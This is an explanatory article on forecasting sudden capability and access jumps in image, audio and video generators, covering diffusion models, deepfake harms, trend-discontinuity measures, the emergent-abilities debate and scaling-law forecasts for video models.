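# Forecasting dangerous capability jumps in generative media before release

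## Generative media, its dangers and the problem of timing

Generative media are images, sounds and videos that a trained model produces. The term also covers the models themselves. A user types a description, or supplies a photograph or recording, and receives a picture or clip within seconds or minutes. Advertisers, filmmakers and hobbyists use these systems for ordinary work, but the same systems can make deepfakes, which are synthetic media that show a real person doing or saying something they never did or said.

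Progress in generative media has seemed to the public to come in bursts. In February 2024, for example, OpenAI showed clips from its video generator Sora that looked far better than anything most viewers had seen. A capability jump is a gain that is large compared with the preceding trend, or one that crosses a threshold that matters for harm. An access jump is a sudden rise in the number of people who can use an existing capability. It can happen because the price falls, a tool becomes easier to use, or a developer releases a model's parameters, known as open weights, for anyone to download, run and modify. Laws, detection tools and safeguards take months or years to prepare, so the ability to forecast either kind of jump matters a good deal.

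### How a diffusion model makes a picture

Many of today's image and video generators are diffusion models, which make a picture by removing noise step by step. Training runs in the opposite direction. A program takes a real picture and mixes in a little random noise, then a little more, until only static remains. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, showed that this method could yield high-quality images. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models for Styled Walking Synthesis* (2022), which applies it to animated human movement, gives the formulas in compact form. One noising step amounts to:

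xₜ = √(1 − βₜ) · xₜ₋₁ + √βₜ · ε

Here xₜ₋₁ is the picture before the step, xₜ is the picture after it, ε is fresh random noise, and βₜ is a small number that sets how much noise the step adds. If βₜ is 0.02, the step multiplies the picture by about 0.99 and adds noise with a standard deviation of about 0.14. A thousand such steps leave less than a ten-thousandth of the original signal.

The network receives a noisy picture and the step number, and outputs an estimate of the noise. Training reduces an error called the loss, which in this case is the average of ‖ε − ε̂(xₜ, t)‖², the squared difference between the true noise and the estimate ε̂. A network that does this well can also make pictures, because anyone who knows the noise in an image can subtract it and see what lies underneath. *A-STAR* (2023), a study of text-to-image models, lists what happens when a user enters a prompt:

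1. A text encoder, which is a separate network trained on language, turns the prompt into numbers.
2. The program draws a small grid of pure random noise.
3. The denoising network estimates the noise in the grid, with the encoded prompt as a guide. The program removes some of that noise and repeats the step many times.
4. A decoder expands the cleaned grid into a full-size image.

The prompt affects the image during the third step through cross-attention, which calculates how much each word should count in each region of the picture. *A-STAR* mapped these weights for a prompt with a cat and a bird, and found that the weight for each animal's word fell where that animal appeared in the image. The broad layout forms early. *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control* (2022) reports that Imagen, a Google system from 2022, fixes most of the composition in a draft of only 64 by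 64 pixels, which later stages enlarge.

The small grid and the decoder save computation. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) reports that training a powerful model directly on pixels often takes hundreds of GPU days (a GPU is the kind of chip that does most AI computing). It proposed adding and removing noise on a compressed version of the image instead. Stable Diffusion, which grew out of this work and appeared with open weights in August 2022, could run on a home graphics card.

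Generation speed improved separately from quality. Diffusion models needed hundreds to thousands of denoising passes to produce a single sample, as the survey *Generative AI in Depth* (Yazdani, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes. Song, Meng and Ermon (2020) showed in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models* how to produce high-quality samples 10 to 50 times faster with the same training procedure. Speedups like this reduce the computation needed for each picture but leave its quality roughly unchanged, so a forecaster who tracks only quality can miss them.

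### What video and sound add

A video generator applies the same procedure to many frames together. The hard part is keeping the frames consistent. A face has to stay the same when the head turns, and a cup that passes behind a hand has to be there when the hand moves away. OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) says the original Sora showed the first signs of this "object permanence", and attributes them to an increase in training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model). The problem has since shrunk but not disappeared. DoNews' *实测｜想做AI视频，不知道用哪款模型？*, which tested four Chinese video models in November 2026, relays creators' complaints about a lead character whose face changes from one shot to the next, noodles that twist implausibly around chopsticks, and shop signs full of garbled characters.

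Developers can produce sound and video one after the other, by generating a soundtrack for a finished video or animating a face to fit a finished recording. This works well when one of the two can serve as a fixed timeline, as *DreamX-Creator 1.0* (2026) points out, but the sound and picture cannot then influence each other during generation. Newer systems generate both at once. Several open models pair a video network with an audio network and use cross-attention to pass information both ways. *OmniVAE* (2026) describes this arrangement as a pair of towers. MM-Diffusion, an early system of this type, was trained on only about ten hours of material, which limited what it could do outside that material.

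Speech is the hardest part, because viewers notice when lips and words are out of sync by a fraction of a second. *MM-Sonate* (2026) treats lip synchronization as an underexplored problem and adds voice cloning to the joint generation of video and audio, so a single model can produce the picture, the words and an imitation of a particular person's voice. A forger previously needed separate tools for these and some skill in combining them.

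### The main dangers

Impersonation for fraud is the most direct danger. A criminal can telephone a parent in their child's voice, or join a video call with the face of a company's finance director, and ask for an urgent payment. Developers have built checks against this. Google's Gemini Omni requires users to record themselves speaking a series of numbers before it will create an avatar of them, and it puts an invisible watermark on every video, according to eWeek's *Google’s Gemini Omni Wants to ‘Create Anything’ From AI Video Prompts*. These measures apply only to Google's service, so they do not stop a forger who runs an open-weights model.

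Sexual images made without consent were the first widespread use of deepfakes. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) lists editing among the successful uses of diffusion models, which can alter an existing photograph as well as generate a new one. An offender can therefore start from an ordinary portrait on a social media account. The victims are mostly women and girls. Some offenders make sexual images of children, either from photographs of real children or from text alone. These images harm the children whose photographs are used, and police may spend days trying to identify and rescue a child who does not exist.

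Fabricated evidence is harder to define. It includes a forged recording of a candidate in the last days of an election campaign, a false photograph attached to an insurance claim, and a fake video that one parent submits against the other in a custody case. Once people know that convincing forgeries exist, a guilty person can also dismiss a genuine recording as fake. Legal scholars call this advantage the liar's dividend.

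The technical requirements differ widely between these cases. Telephone fraud needs only a voice, and the poor quality of the line hides flaws. A sexual image can humiliate its victim even when everyone knows it is fake. A forged recording needs much higher quality if it must survive a forensic examination in court, but less if it only has to circulate for a weekend. A new video model may therefore change little about telephone fraud or sexual images, which older and cheaper tools already made possible.

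### From 2014 to late 2026

The modern history of generative media starts with generative adversarial networks. As Yazdani and colleagues explain, developers train two networks against each other, a generator that produces images and a discriminator that classifies images as real or generated. Training adjusts the generator until the discriminator can no longer tell the difference. The results could be striking, but training was unstable, and a generator often produced only a few kinds of image, over and over. Diffusion, a method researchers first proposed in 2015, took some years to catch up. In 2020, Ho and colleagues reported that its image quality on one set of photographs was similar to that of an existing adversarial network.

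Arena (2026), a website where visitors compare two outputs and vote for the better one, is a useful check on the present state of the field. It converts the votes into Elo-style scores, and the difference between two models' scores predicts how often people will prefer one model's output to the other's. On 1 December 2026 its text-to-video ranking covered 51 models and nearly 984,000 votes. Google's Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash led with 1,541 points, Kling 4.0 from the Chinese company Kuaishou was fourth with 1,505, and the original Sora was 48th. A lower-ranked model can still be better in some respects. Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash makes clips of up to 15 seconds, as Oberoi (2026) reports in *Google announces Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash*, while Kling 4.0 makes 30 seconds at 4K resolution in one pass, according to 钛媒体's *价格从“元”降到“分”，AI视频的下半场开打了*, a Chinese article on falling video prices.

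| Date | Advance | What it added | Who could use it at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Generative adversarial networks | New images from two competing networks | Researchers |
| Late 2017 | Face swaps | One person's face on another's body in existing video | Hobbyists with a good graphics card |
| 2022 | Text-to-image diffusion | A picture of almost any scene a user could describe | Anyone, once Stable Diffusion's weights were open |
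| 2023 | Cheap voice cloning | An imitation of a voice from a minute or so of recording | Anyone, through low-cost web services |
| February 2024 | Sora | Coherent video from text, up to a minute long | Selected testers; paying users from December 2024 |
| 2025 | Video with native sound (Veo 3, Sora 2) | Speech, effects and picture from one process | Subscribers and app users |
| October–November 2026 | Kling 4.0, Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash | Longer clips, steadier characters, editing by conversation | Mostly paying users; some features free |

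The last column does not follow the order of technical difficulty. Face swaps were crude, yet they reached hobbyists almost immediately. Sora was a much larger technical step, and OpenAI released it with the *Sora System Card* in December 2024, ten months after first showing it.

### The Collingridge dilemma

A government that wanted to limit the harm from any of these advances would have faced an awkward choice about when to act. In his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*, David Collingridge attributed this difficulty to two problems. The information problem is that nobody can easily predict a technology's effects until it is extensively developed and widely used. The power problem is that by then the technology is entrenched, and controlling or changing it is expensive, difficult and slow.

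In 2020, diffusion models roughly matched an older method at generating small photographs. That was the time for regulators to discuss what training data developers could use, or whether they should publish model weights, but little suggested that the discussion was urgent. Two years later, Stable Diffusion was on personal computers around the world, and no authority could recall the copies.

Investment also entrenches a technology. According to DoNews, Kuaishou announced in early November 2026 that its Kling business had raised 19.8 billion yuan from outside investors at a valuation of about 18 billion dollars. Even a developer's decision to withdraw its own product changes less than one might expect. OpenAI withdrew the Sora product in April 2026, one of several side projects it dropped that used a lot of computing power, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora*. By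 December, thirteen other models ranked above Sora 2 Pro on Arena.

Forecasting aims to reduce uncertainty about a technology's effects while the technology is still fairly easy to control. A forecast's value depends on lead time, the interval between a usable warning and the arrival of the capability or the harm. Collingridge put more trust in keeping technologies easy to correct than in predicting them.

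### Three questions for a forecaster

"When will deepfakes become dangerous?" is too vague to forecast because it combines three questions: when a capability will exist, when many people will have it, and when harm will follow.

A forecast of when a capability will first exist covers the best system anywhere, including unreleased ones. It needs a threshold that an outsider could check, such as generating a one-minute video with speech that most viewers take for a camera recording. Forecasters can use research papers, training compute and test scores as evidence, but the first public sign may come late because a developer can have a working model for months before showing it.

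Forecasting wide access means following prices, free services and open weights, all of which can change quickly. Google cut the price of Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash by 30 per cent and offers 15-second clips in its Google Vids application at no additional cost (Nangia, 2026, *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash*). Artificial Analysis' *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* dates Seedance 2.0, a closed ByteDance model that was then at the top of the list, to March 2026, and its *AA-Video-T2V v2.1 (Open Weights)* dates MiniMax H3, which anyone can download, to July. Only 24 points separate the two on Arena's December ranking, so voters would choose the ByteDance model about 53 times in 100. By that rough measure, the open model was four months behind. The comparison reflects what viewers like and does not measure how well either model imitates a particular person, or whether an ordinary computer can run it.

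Besides the technology, harm requires someone who wants to cause it and finds the new tool better than the old ones, and a bank, platform or court that fails to stop it. Harm can follow a new tool almost immediately. In late 2017, the people who shared the first face-swap tools were already using them to make pornographic videos of actresses. It can also come much later, if criminals do well enough with forged emails and see no reason to change. Harm is also the hardest of the three to measure afterwards, because some victims of fraud are too embarrassed to report it, and a person may never learn that sexual images of them are circulating. A forecast of harm should therefore specify the count that will be used to judge it, such as police reports or bank losses in a given year.

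The most useful forecast depends on who has to act on it. A laboratory deciding on safeguards needs to know before release what its next model will be able to do. The date of wide access matters more to a social media platform, because uploads will rise then. A bank considering whether to stop accepting voices as proof of identity needs a forecast of voice cloning specifically, and could reasonably ignore a record-breaking video model.

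## How steady improvement can look like a sudden jump

An advance that looks sudden may be a real break in the trend, steady progress that crosses a threshold, or a jump in access. A forecaster has to distinguish these cases because the evidence that precedes each one is different.

### Counting the years that arrive at once

AI Impacts, a research project on the likely course of AI, measures a break in a trend in years. In AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), the size of a discontinuity is how much earlier a level of performance arrived than the old trend implied:

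size = (gain since the last data point ÷ earlier gain per year) − years elapsed

Suppose a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. An invention now takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate but took five years, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity moderate if it is at least 10 years and large if it is at least 100. It also calls a discontinuity "robust" when the new point clearly departs from a well-formed earlier trend.

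The project examined 38 technological trends and found a large, robust discontinuity in 12 of them. That share is an upper bound for trends in general, because the project chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. Two famous cases in AI did not qualify as even moderate discontinuities. AlexNet, the network that set off the deep-learning boom in 2012, did not put image recognition more than ten years ahead of the earlier trend, although the comparison had only two earlier years of data. The Elo rating of the best chess program also never jumped more than ten years ahead of its trend between 1984 and 2018.

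Whether progress looks like a sudden jump depends on the curve the analyst fits to the earlier points. The tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships has eleven moderate discontinuities between 1637 and 1876 if the analyst assumes linear or exponential growth, but none if the analyst assumes hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate itself keeps rising. It also depends on what the analyst measures. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of trend in energy per unit of weight, but AI Impacts found no clear advance in explosive power per dollar.

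Ten years is too coarse a cut-off for generative media, but the same calculation works in months. Suppose the best score on a test had been rising by 10 points a month, and a new model then beat the record by 60 points after one month. That score would have arrived five months early, and a platform that had counted on six months to prepare for it would have had only one.

The formula fails when the earlier rate is zero, as it is for the first product of any kind. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* treats such cases separately and argues that if a first product matters, it should also change some broader measure that already had a history. For example, the first minute-long generated video looks like a leap from nothing, but it is also another point in the existing series of generated clip lengths.

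### Thresholds, conjunctions and retries

A change can seem sudden even when the underlying trend has no break. AI Impacts gives the example of boats that improve a little each year until one can reach the next island. The three models below use invented numbers to illustrate how this can happen with generated video.

The simplest model is a threshold. Let q be a clip's technical quality on a scale from 0 to 100, and let the chance that viewers accept the clip as real be:

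P = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.2(q − 50)))

When quality rises from 20 to 30, this chance rises from 0.2 to 1.8 per cent, which hardly anyone would notice. When quality rises from 40 to 60, the chance rises from 12 to 88 per cent. If quality grows by a steady 10 points a year, most of the change the public sees happens within two years.

The early figures do contain a warning. Every ten points of quality multiply the odds of acceptance by about 7.4, at the bottom of the curve as well as in the middle, so the odds form a straight line when plotted on a logarithmic scale. But small tests can miss it. At a quality of 30, a test with 100 independent judgments has about a one-in-six chance of finding no deceived viewers.

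Forecasters can also predict roughly when the change will come more easily than how many viewers a clip will fool on a given date. If a forecaster expects a quality of 50 but could be off by up to five points either way, the true acceptance rate could be anywhere from 27 to 73 per cent. If quality grows by 10 points a year, the same error moves the crossing date by at most six months either way.

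A second model is a conjunction, in which a clip fails if any of its parts fails. Suppose ten features must all be right, such as the face, hands, shadows and lip movements. If the generator gets each one right with probability r, and the errors are independent, the share of flawless clips is r¹⁰. That share is 11 per cent when r is 0.80, 60 per cent when r is 0.95, and 90 per cent when r is 0.99.

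Retries, by contrast, raise the chance of success, because a user who can throw away failures needs only one success. If each attempt succeeds with probability s, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ. When s is 10 per cent, 20 attempts give an 88 per cent chance. The table combines retries with the ten-feature conjunction.

| Reliability of each feature | Flawless on the first attempt | At least one flawless clip in 20 attempts |
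|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.6% | 11% |
| 0.70 | 3% | 44% |
| 0.80 | 11% | 90% |
| 0.95 | 60% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.99 | 90% | Over 99.9% |

For someone who gets one attempt, the chance of success rises from 11 to 90 per cent as reliability goes from 0.80 to 0.99. Someone who can keep trying sees the same rise between 0.60 and 0.80. A forger who needs only one convincing recording can therefore succeed with a generator that most users still find disappointing. An impostor on a live video call needs a more reliable generator because they cannot discard a bad moment.

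Real errors are not independent. If faults cluster in the same clips, more clips are flawless than r¹⁰ implies, and if a generator always fails at a particular scene, retrying does not help. People can also repair the output. AI Impacts argues that, in automation generally, a new system seldom has to replace a person all at once, because people can combine it with what they already have. A forger who adds the voice and the background with other tools might need the generator to get five features right instead of ten. At a reliability of 0.80 per feature, that raises the share of usable clips from 11 to 33 per cent.

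AI Impacts offers an economic argument against expecting jumps at thresholds. If guns became a hundred times more useful at a certain bullet speed, it argues, manufacturers would spend heavily to reach that speed, and the first guns to do so would cost so much that buyers would see no great leap in value. The same is probably true of video good enough for advertisements, which many companies are paying to develop. The argument is less reassuring about harm, because developers do not aim for the quality at which a forgery gets past a bank's checks and may reach it while pursuing another goal.

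### The dispute over emergent abilities

Language model researchers have argued since 2022 about whether sudden gains are real or come from how they score their tests. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and lists dozens of examples. In one arithmetic test, versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training compute, then improved sharply at about 2 × 10²² operations.

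Scores that stay flat as models grow can mislead experts. The largest GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected that the model's design was the cause and suggested training a different kind of model. Google's PaLM later beat chance without such a redesign, using about eight times as much training compute.

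Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, offered an explanation that is essentially the conjunction model. A language model produces text in small units called tokens. If it gets each token right with probability p, and a test gives credit only when all L tokens are right, the score is roughly pᴸ. The score can rise sharply while p rises smoothly. They found that more than 92 per cent of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tests, appeared under just two all-or-nothing scoring rules.

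They also tested the explanation directly. When they rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by counting wrong tokens, the sudden gains became gradual. When they kept the strict scoring but added more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance. Finally, they created a jump on purpose in small networks trained to compress and rebuild photographs. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew, but when they counted a photograph as rebuilt only if its error was below a chosen cut-off, the ability seemed to appear abruptly. Researchers had not reported emergent abilities in large vision models, which Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, connects with their use of less strict scores.

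There are good objections to this explanation. Wei and colleagues had already noticed that the loss improves while accuracy is still flat, but they could not predict from this the scale at which accuracy would start to rise sharply. They also found jumps in classification tasks, where a model gives a single answer and partial credit is impossible.

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) argues that continuous scores can mislead too. It gives the example of the Brier score, which measures the squared error of a model's probabilities (lower is better). On questions with four equally common answers, a model that always puts all its confidence in the first option scores 1.5 on average. A model that gives every option 25 per cent scores 0.75, half as much, though neither model has learned anything about the questions. According to *Why are LLMs'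 abilities emergent?* (2025), a review of the dispute, the 2024 paper concluded that abilities appear when the loss reaches a tipping point, and that this tipping point remains even when continuous scores are used.

Chance can also produce an apparent jump. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports that, at many sizes, models trained on addition that differed only in their random starting conditions fell into a high-scoring and a low-scoring cluster on longer sums. A series of increasingly large models could therefore show a smooth trend or a breakthrough, depending on which cluster each model fell into. A developer that trains only one model at its largest size cannot tell how its result compares with those that other random starting conditions would have produced.

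*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still treats the suddenness as contested, but the two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Schaeffer and colleagues did not deny that some abilities might emerge abruptly. They advise forecasters to use continuous measures, or very large tests if an all-or-nothing measure is unavoidable. For a video generator, this means tracking the reliability of hands, faces and lip movements separately instead of waiting for the first flawless clip.

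The forecaster still has to convert reliability into harm, which often depends on an all-or-nothing result, such as whether a bank clerk makes a transfer or refuses it. Schaeffer and colleagues knew of no study on whether human judgment has this kind of threshold, so forecasters have to test real viewers and listeners to make the conversion.

If Wei and colleagues are right about even a minority of abilities, a series of zero scores is weak evidence that an ability is far away. Forecasters should also assign some probability to abilities that nobody has listed. Wei points out in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that researchers have not tested every possible task and so do not know everything that existing models can do. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that performance on particular tasks remains hard to extrapolate even with carefully constructed measures.

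### How diffusion models learn to combine concepts

In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) trained small diffusion models to draw circles and triangles that were red or blue and large or small. The training images covered only some of the eight combinations, and the researchers then asked the models for the missing ones. The models could draw combinations that differed from the nearest training images by one feature after about 20 passes through the data. The ability to draw the small blue triangle, which differed by two features, appeared suddenly after about 40 passes.

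In one study, researchers scored each picture by multiplying the probabilities that its shape, colour and size were correct. Progress on one test picture, a small blue triangle, was abrupt by this measure but smooth when they averaged the three probabilities instead. They considered the smooth measure deceptive, whereas Schaeffer and colleagues regard smooth measures as the better guide. Both views are reasonable, because the average is more useful for predicting progress and the product shows whether the model has drawn what the user asked for. Multiplication was only part of the reason for the jump. The model also learned to change colours much later than shapes and sizes, which held back the whole picture until near the end of training. Tracking colour alone would have given a better idea of when the model would draw the triangle correctly.

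The team summed up the process in a formula. If a model has a probability p of learning each basic skill at any given step, the chance that it has learned all n skills by step t is:

P = (1 − (1 − p)ᵗ)ⁿ

With p at 0.05, a model has an even chance of having learned a single skill after 14 steps, ten skills after 53 and a hundred skills after 97. Combinations that need more skills take longer, but not in proportion to the number of skills. Many combinations therefore become possible at about the same time, as the model learns the last basic skills.

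This matters for developers who remove sexual or violent pictures from their training data. The models learned some concepts only after the number of examples passed a critical level, and Okawa and colleagues suggest that imperfect filtering may be enough if it keeps the remaining examples below that level. But the models also drew a small blue triangle without seeing one in training. A generator might likewise combine a harmless photograph of a person with sexual content learned from pictures of other people. The team found similar patterns, with exceptions, in a dataset of celebrity faces, and warned against applying the results directly to large commercial models.

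A model can also have an ability that ordinary prompts do not reveal. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) repeated this kind of experiment and tried two other ways of getting the missing picture, a small blue circle. One was to alter the network's internal signals, and the other was to exaggerate the blue in the prompt. Both worked from about 6,000 training steps. With ordinary prompts, some of the five runs succeeded only after about 8,000 steps and others never did. Neither the loss nor the accuracy curve showed when the ability had formed.

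They saw a more extreme version with the celebrity faces. After two million steps, ordinary prompts still did not produce women wearing hats, a combination missing from the training data, but changing the model's internal signals could produce them. Users who find a better way to prompt a model can therefore cause an apparent jump without any change to its parameters. Further training can have a similar effect. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that training after the main run often brings out latent abilities in language models, which leaves large differences between models that used similar amounts of compute.

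Other experiments suggest that some stages of learning come in a predictable order. In *How compositional generalization and creativity improve as diffusion models are trained*, Favero, Sclocchi and colleagues (2025) trained diffusion models on artificial data with several levels of structure, much as letters make up words and words make up sentences. The models learned the lowest level first, and each further level needed about m times as much data as the one before, where m is the number of different ways to express the same element. A model trained on photographs also progressed from textures to object-like shapes and then to whole scenes. The rule would help forecast when video will stay coherent for longer, but the researchers chose m themselves in the artificial data, and a forecaster would have to estimate it for real footage.

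Early measurements can also suggest the wrong trend. *Swing-by Dynamics in Concept Learning and Compositional Generalization* (2024) found, first in theory and then in text-prompted diffusion models, that the error on new combinations of concepts can fall, rise and fall again early in training. A forecaster who measured it only during the rise would conclude that the model was getting worse.

Signals inside the network may give earlier warning than its scores. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 small language models that differed only in their random seeds, and predicted when each would learn to continue a sequence it had seen earlier in the text. A simpler mechanism, which looks back at the previous token, always formed first. Its appearance gave a median warning of 975 steps, or about 15 per cent of the training run. A rule based on the loss ranked the models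 equally well but gave only 50 steps' warning.

Howe deliberately tested the method on an artificial language where looking back was useful for other reasons, and it gave a false alarm in all ten models that could not learn the final ability. Combining the method with a second signal removed the false alarms. To build such an alarm for a video generator, researchers would first have to decide which ability they feared and find out what forms in the network before that ability appears.

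### When the same capability reaches more people

A sudden increase in the number of people using a model can look like a jump in capability to anyone who judges by what appears online. Suppose one user in 10,000 wants to make a deepfake of a colleague. A developer with 1,000 testers would most likely have no such user, but could expect about 100 after opening the same model to a million people.

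Falling prices make this effect stronger because the same budget buys more attempts. Suppose a forger has 20 dollars and a generator that succeeds once in 100 attempts. At a dollar per clip, the forger's chance of at least one success is 18 per cent. At ten cents per clip, the chance is 87 per cent, even though the model hasn't changed.

AI Impacts doubts that easy copying causes jumps by itself. A new audio player can spread to millions of computers, but little changes because it usually replaces one that was only slightly worse. By this reasoning, the releases to watch are those that let people do something they could not already do with a free or cheap tool. The number of users of a particular product is a poor measure for the same reason. AI Impacts notes that a new version of an operating system gains users rapidly on launch day, while the total number of operating system users does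 not jump. A forecaster should count how many people can make a convincing voice clone with any tool, rather than how many have signed up for the newest one.

Some of this spread is foreseeable, because abilities that first appear in very large models often reach smaller ones. Wei and colleagues describe a method for training language models to follow instructions. It at first helped only models with about 68 billion parameters, but other researchers soon achieved similar behaviour with 11 billion. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance, although models two to three times its size had not. Smaller models run on cheaper hardware, so once a large closed generator can do something dangerous, forecasters can begin to estimate when a model that runs on a home computer will be able to do it too.

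## Forecasting from scaling laws

A developer can often predict a large model's loss before training it by using a scaling law, a fitted formula that relates the loss to the model's size, the amount of data or the training compute. Language model developers use these formulas routinely, and since 2020 researchers have also fitted them to images and video. Scaling laws give the most exact forecasts in this field, but only of the loss, and much of the difficulty is in using the loss to predict anything a viewer would notice.

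### Fitting the curve

A forecast takes five steps:

1. The developer trains a family of small models that share a design and a dataset but differ in size and length of training.
2. It measures their loss on pictures or clips kept out of training, and notes the lowest loss that any of them reached at each level of compute.
3. It fits a curve through those lowest points.
4. It extends the curve to the larger amount of compute it plans to spend.
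5. It trains the large model and compares the result with the forecast.

The usual curve is a power law plus a constant:

L(C) = L∞ + aC^(−b)

Here C is the training compute and L∞ is the irreducible loss, which would remain however much compute the developer used. Diffusion models have an irreducible loss because many different pictures could produce the same noisy one, so even a perfect network could not always predict which noise to remove. The second term is the reducible loss, where the constant a sets its size and the exponent b sets how quickly it shrinks as compute grows.

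If the exponent b is 0.1, ten times the compute multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−0.1), or about 0.79, and halving that loss takes about 1,000 times the compute. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020) reports this exponent for images of 32 by 32 pixels. By its formula, a training run of one petaflop-day (about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ operations) leaves a reducible loss of 0.143 on top of an irreducible loss of 2.21. Ten petaflop-days leave a reducible loss of 0.114, and a hundred leave 0.090.

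The total loss falls only from 2.353 to 2.324 over the first tenfold increase, or little more than 1 per cent. Henighan and colleagues still took such small gains seriously because, when they retrained their image generators to classify photographs, larger models kept improving at this even after the loss on generating pictures had begun to level off. They suggested that the last small part of the loss may hold much of the information about what a picture shows.

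### From thumbnails to video

The 2020 models generated a picture piece by piece, as a language model generates text, instead of removing noise. Their exponents depended on resolution. Ten times the compute removed about 35 per cent of the reducible loss for pictures of 8 by 8 pixels, 31 per cent at 16 by 16 and 21 per cent at 32 by 32. A forecaster therefore cannot fit a curve to tiny pictures and apply it unchanged to larger ones. For compressed 16-frame video clips, the same increase in compute removed 28 per cent. *Visual Autoregressive Modeling* (2024) later reported power laws for another piece-by-piece image generator, both for its loss and for the share of pieces it predicted wrongly.

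Diffusion models follow the same kind of curve. *Abra* (Chickering, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a study from the video company Luma AI, trained text-to-image models of 60 million to 2 billion parameters with between 10¹⁹ and 10²² operations and found that the loss was as predictable as a language model's. The fit excludes the smallest model because it was a clear outlier. The formulas hold only within a certain range, so forecasters have to judge where that range begins.

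Developers mostly use these laws to choose a model size for a given amount of compute. The same compute can train a large model briefly or a small one for longer, and the best size usually grows as a power of the compute. Tencent's *HunyuanVideo* (2024) describes how the company used this relation to plan an open-weights video model. The team trained seven image models, from 92 million to 6.6 billion parameters, then continued training the best image model of each size on video. In the video fit, the best model for ten times the compute had about 2.3 times as many parameters and used about 4.3 times as much data. The team chose 13 billion parameters after also considering the cost of training and running the model.

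Ge, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chimera*, a study from Adobe, trained every model from scratch, with 30 runs on video and 36 on images. They estimated the best size in three ways, and the results agreed fairly well. The exponent was 0.48 to 0.52 for images and 0.53 to 0.56 for video. A possible reason for the difference is that a video model must represent movement as well as appearance, and so benefits more from extra parameters. They also fitted a formula for the video loss with separate terms for the number of parameters, N, and the number of video tokens processed in training, D (a token here is a small block of compressed video):

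L(N, D) = 0.124 + 8.07 · N^(−0.330) + 145.2 · D^(−0.394)

Yin, Zhao and colleagues (2024) fitted a similar formula to smaller models in *Towards Precise Scaling Laws for Video Diffusion Transformers*. Some of the researchers worked at Kuaishou, which makes Kling. The table compares what the four studies imply for a developer that multiplies its compute by 1,000.

| Study | How the video models learned | Exponent for the best size | Growth in the best size |
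|---|---|---|---|
| Henighan and colleagues | Piece by piece, from scratch | 0.71 | About 135 times |
| *HunyuanVideo* | Diffusion-type training, starting from image models | 0.36 | About 12 times |
| Yin and colleagues | Diffusion, at low resolution | 0.41 | About 18 times |
| Ge and colleagues | Diffusion-type training, from scratch | 0.54–0.56 | About 43 to 49 times |

The scaling laws clearly exist, but their constants are specific to a particular training recipe and can be uncertain even within one study. When Ge and colleagues refitted their video formula to random subsets of the models, the middle 80 per cent of the exponent estimates ranged from 0.47 to 0.80.

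### How close the forecasts came

Yin and colleagues fitted their formula to four models with between 17 million and 260 million parameters. They then trained two larger models, with 1.07 billion and 0.72 billion parameters, whose losses differed from the forecasts by 0.03 and 0.15 per cent. Training the 0.72-billion-parameter model used almost 100 times as much compute as the largest budget in their experiments to find the best model size.

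This accuracy depended on careful tuning, because a curve fitted to badly tuned small models partly reflects the bad tuning. Video diffusion models were more sensitive than language models to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the model, and to the batch size, which is the number of examples per step. Two ways of estimating the best-size exponent differed by 30 per cent when the settings were fixed and poorly chosen, but by less than 4 per cent when each model had its best settings.

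A study of driving video published in August 2026 shows the whole procedure, including a forecast made before the large model existed. Besnier, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can 5.500 Hours of Driving Take You?*, carried out more than 200 training runs with models of 1.6 million to 1.1 billion parameters. The models learned to continue a scene from its first frame. With C in trillions of operations, the best results followed:

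L(C) = 0.0522 + 0.5955 · C^(−0.154)

The team planned to train a model with 9 billion parameters, eight times as many as the largest model used to fit the formula, using about 1.4 × 10²¹ operations. The formula predicted a loss of 0.0753. The finished model reached 0.0781, so the prediction was off by 3.6 per cent.

That error is larger than it sounds because most of the loss is irreducible. The model with 1.1 billion parameters had already reached 0.0828, so the forecast was for an improvement of 0.0075. The actual improvement was 0.0047, less than two-thirds of the forecast, even though the large model trained on 12 million clips and the forecast assumed 10 million. According to the fitted formula, less than half the planned compute should have been enough to reach the actual loss of 0.0781. Besnier and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to a change in the training recipe. They had to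 cut the large model's learning rate because it became unstable during training.

The same caution applies to other studies. Ge and colleagues report a median error of 0.49 per cent for their video formula. For a model with 2 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, the formula gives a reducible loss of only a tenth of the total, so the same error would be about 5 per cent of the reducible part.

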